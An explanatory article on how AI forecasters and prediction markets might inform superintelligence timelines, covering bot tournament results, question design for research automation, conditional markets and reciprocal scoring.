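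Some AI forecasters also trade. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the founder of Preseen claims that its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes him but reports no independent check. Such profits wouldn't require better judgement than a top human's, since an AI can search hundreds of small markets a week for mistakes. The founder added that his AI had already taken most of the easy profits and that similar AIs were starting to compete with it.

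It is less clear that AI forecasters add independent information. The ten highest-ranked independent bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Combining bots improved accuracy at first, but teams of more than about ten bots did worse. Some of that decline came from adding weaker bots, but shared errors would also limit the benefit of combining bots.

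Bots' forecasts can still be useful when they differ from people's. In a 2024 example from Metaculus, bots gave a 62% chance that China's youth unemployment rate would exceed 18% in August, while professional forecasters gave 6%. The rate did exceed 18%, but Metaculus chose this example because it was one of the bots' biggest wins.

The tournament questions settled within a few months, so these results don't show that AI can forecast superintelligence. An AI asked about superintelligence would search the web and find the same published timelines that human forecasters read. Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with computer checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. He didn't accept the answers because he doubted that their skill extends to events so unlike those in their tests.

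### Better-designed questions

A contract that settles next year can be informative about superintelligence if the result would change people's forecasts. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 30% chance by 2031 and thinks there is a 40% chance that AI's contribution to research speed will double by the end of 2027. If it does, she will raise her forecast to 54%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 14%. Either result would change her forecast by at least 16 percentage points, while the result of a contract on next week's most popular chatbot might not change it at all.

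The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people looked for questions that would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Some of them gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and others gave it 0.12%.

Research automation is a good subject for such contracts, but the available measures have problems. Anthropic uses its own models to rate how much of its research Claude leads, and METR's estimate relies on judgement and redacted evidence. Employees would also know many of the results early. A repeated test on unpublished research questions, with judges who didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the work, would be slower and more expensive but harder to dispute.

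Conditional markets could in principle show what a policy would do. Traders bet on the outcome in one contract if the policy goes ahead and in another if it doesn't, and they get their money back on the contract whose condition isn't met. But governments don't choose policies at random. In the earlier example, fast and slow progress were equally likely, and a slowdown had a 50% chance if progress was fast and a 10% chance if it was slow. Suppose a slowdown halves the chance of superintelligence by the deadline, from 80% to 40% if progress is fast and from 20% to 10% if it is slow.

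The contract that assumes a slowdown would then trade at 35 cents, and the one that assumes no slowdown at 41 cents, as before. Slowing down halves the chance in both cases, but the prices are close because slowdowns happen mostly when progress is fast. A reader might therefore wrongly conclude that slowing down makes little difference. Astral Codex Ten suggests asking an AI forecaster directly what the policy would cause, but nobody could grade its answer. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that their intended users haven't adopted them.

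Paying interest on stakes is a simpler improvement, but it probably wouldn't remove all of the bias. On Kalshi, more than a month before settlement, b was 1.74 for sport but 0.96 for entertainment. The cost of waiting alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Forecasters could also earn rewards on a question about 2050 without waiting for the outcome. In reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for its long-run questions, participants earn rewards for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. If everyone expects the others to work hard and answer honestly, the best strategy is to do the same.

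The drawback of this scoring method is that it rewards agreement. An employee with private evidence that superintelligence is close would score better by predicting the uninformed consensus than by reporting what she knows. The results are also easy to misread. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report after critics objected that it had presented predictions of the panel's answers as ordinary probabilities. The revised wording is that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress most closely matches the "rapid" scenario, which is different from a 23% chance that the scenario will happen.
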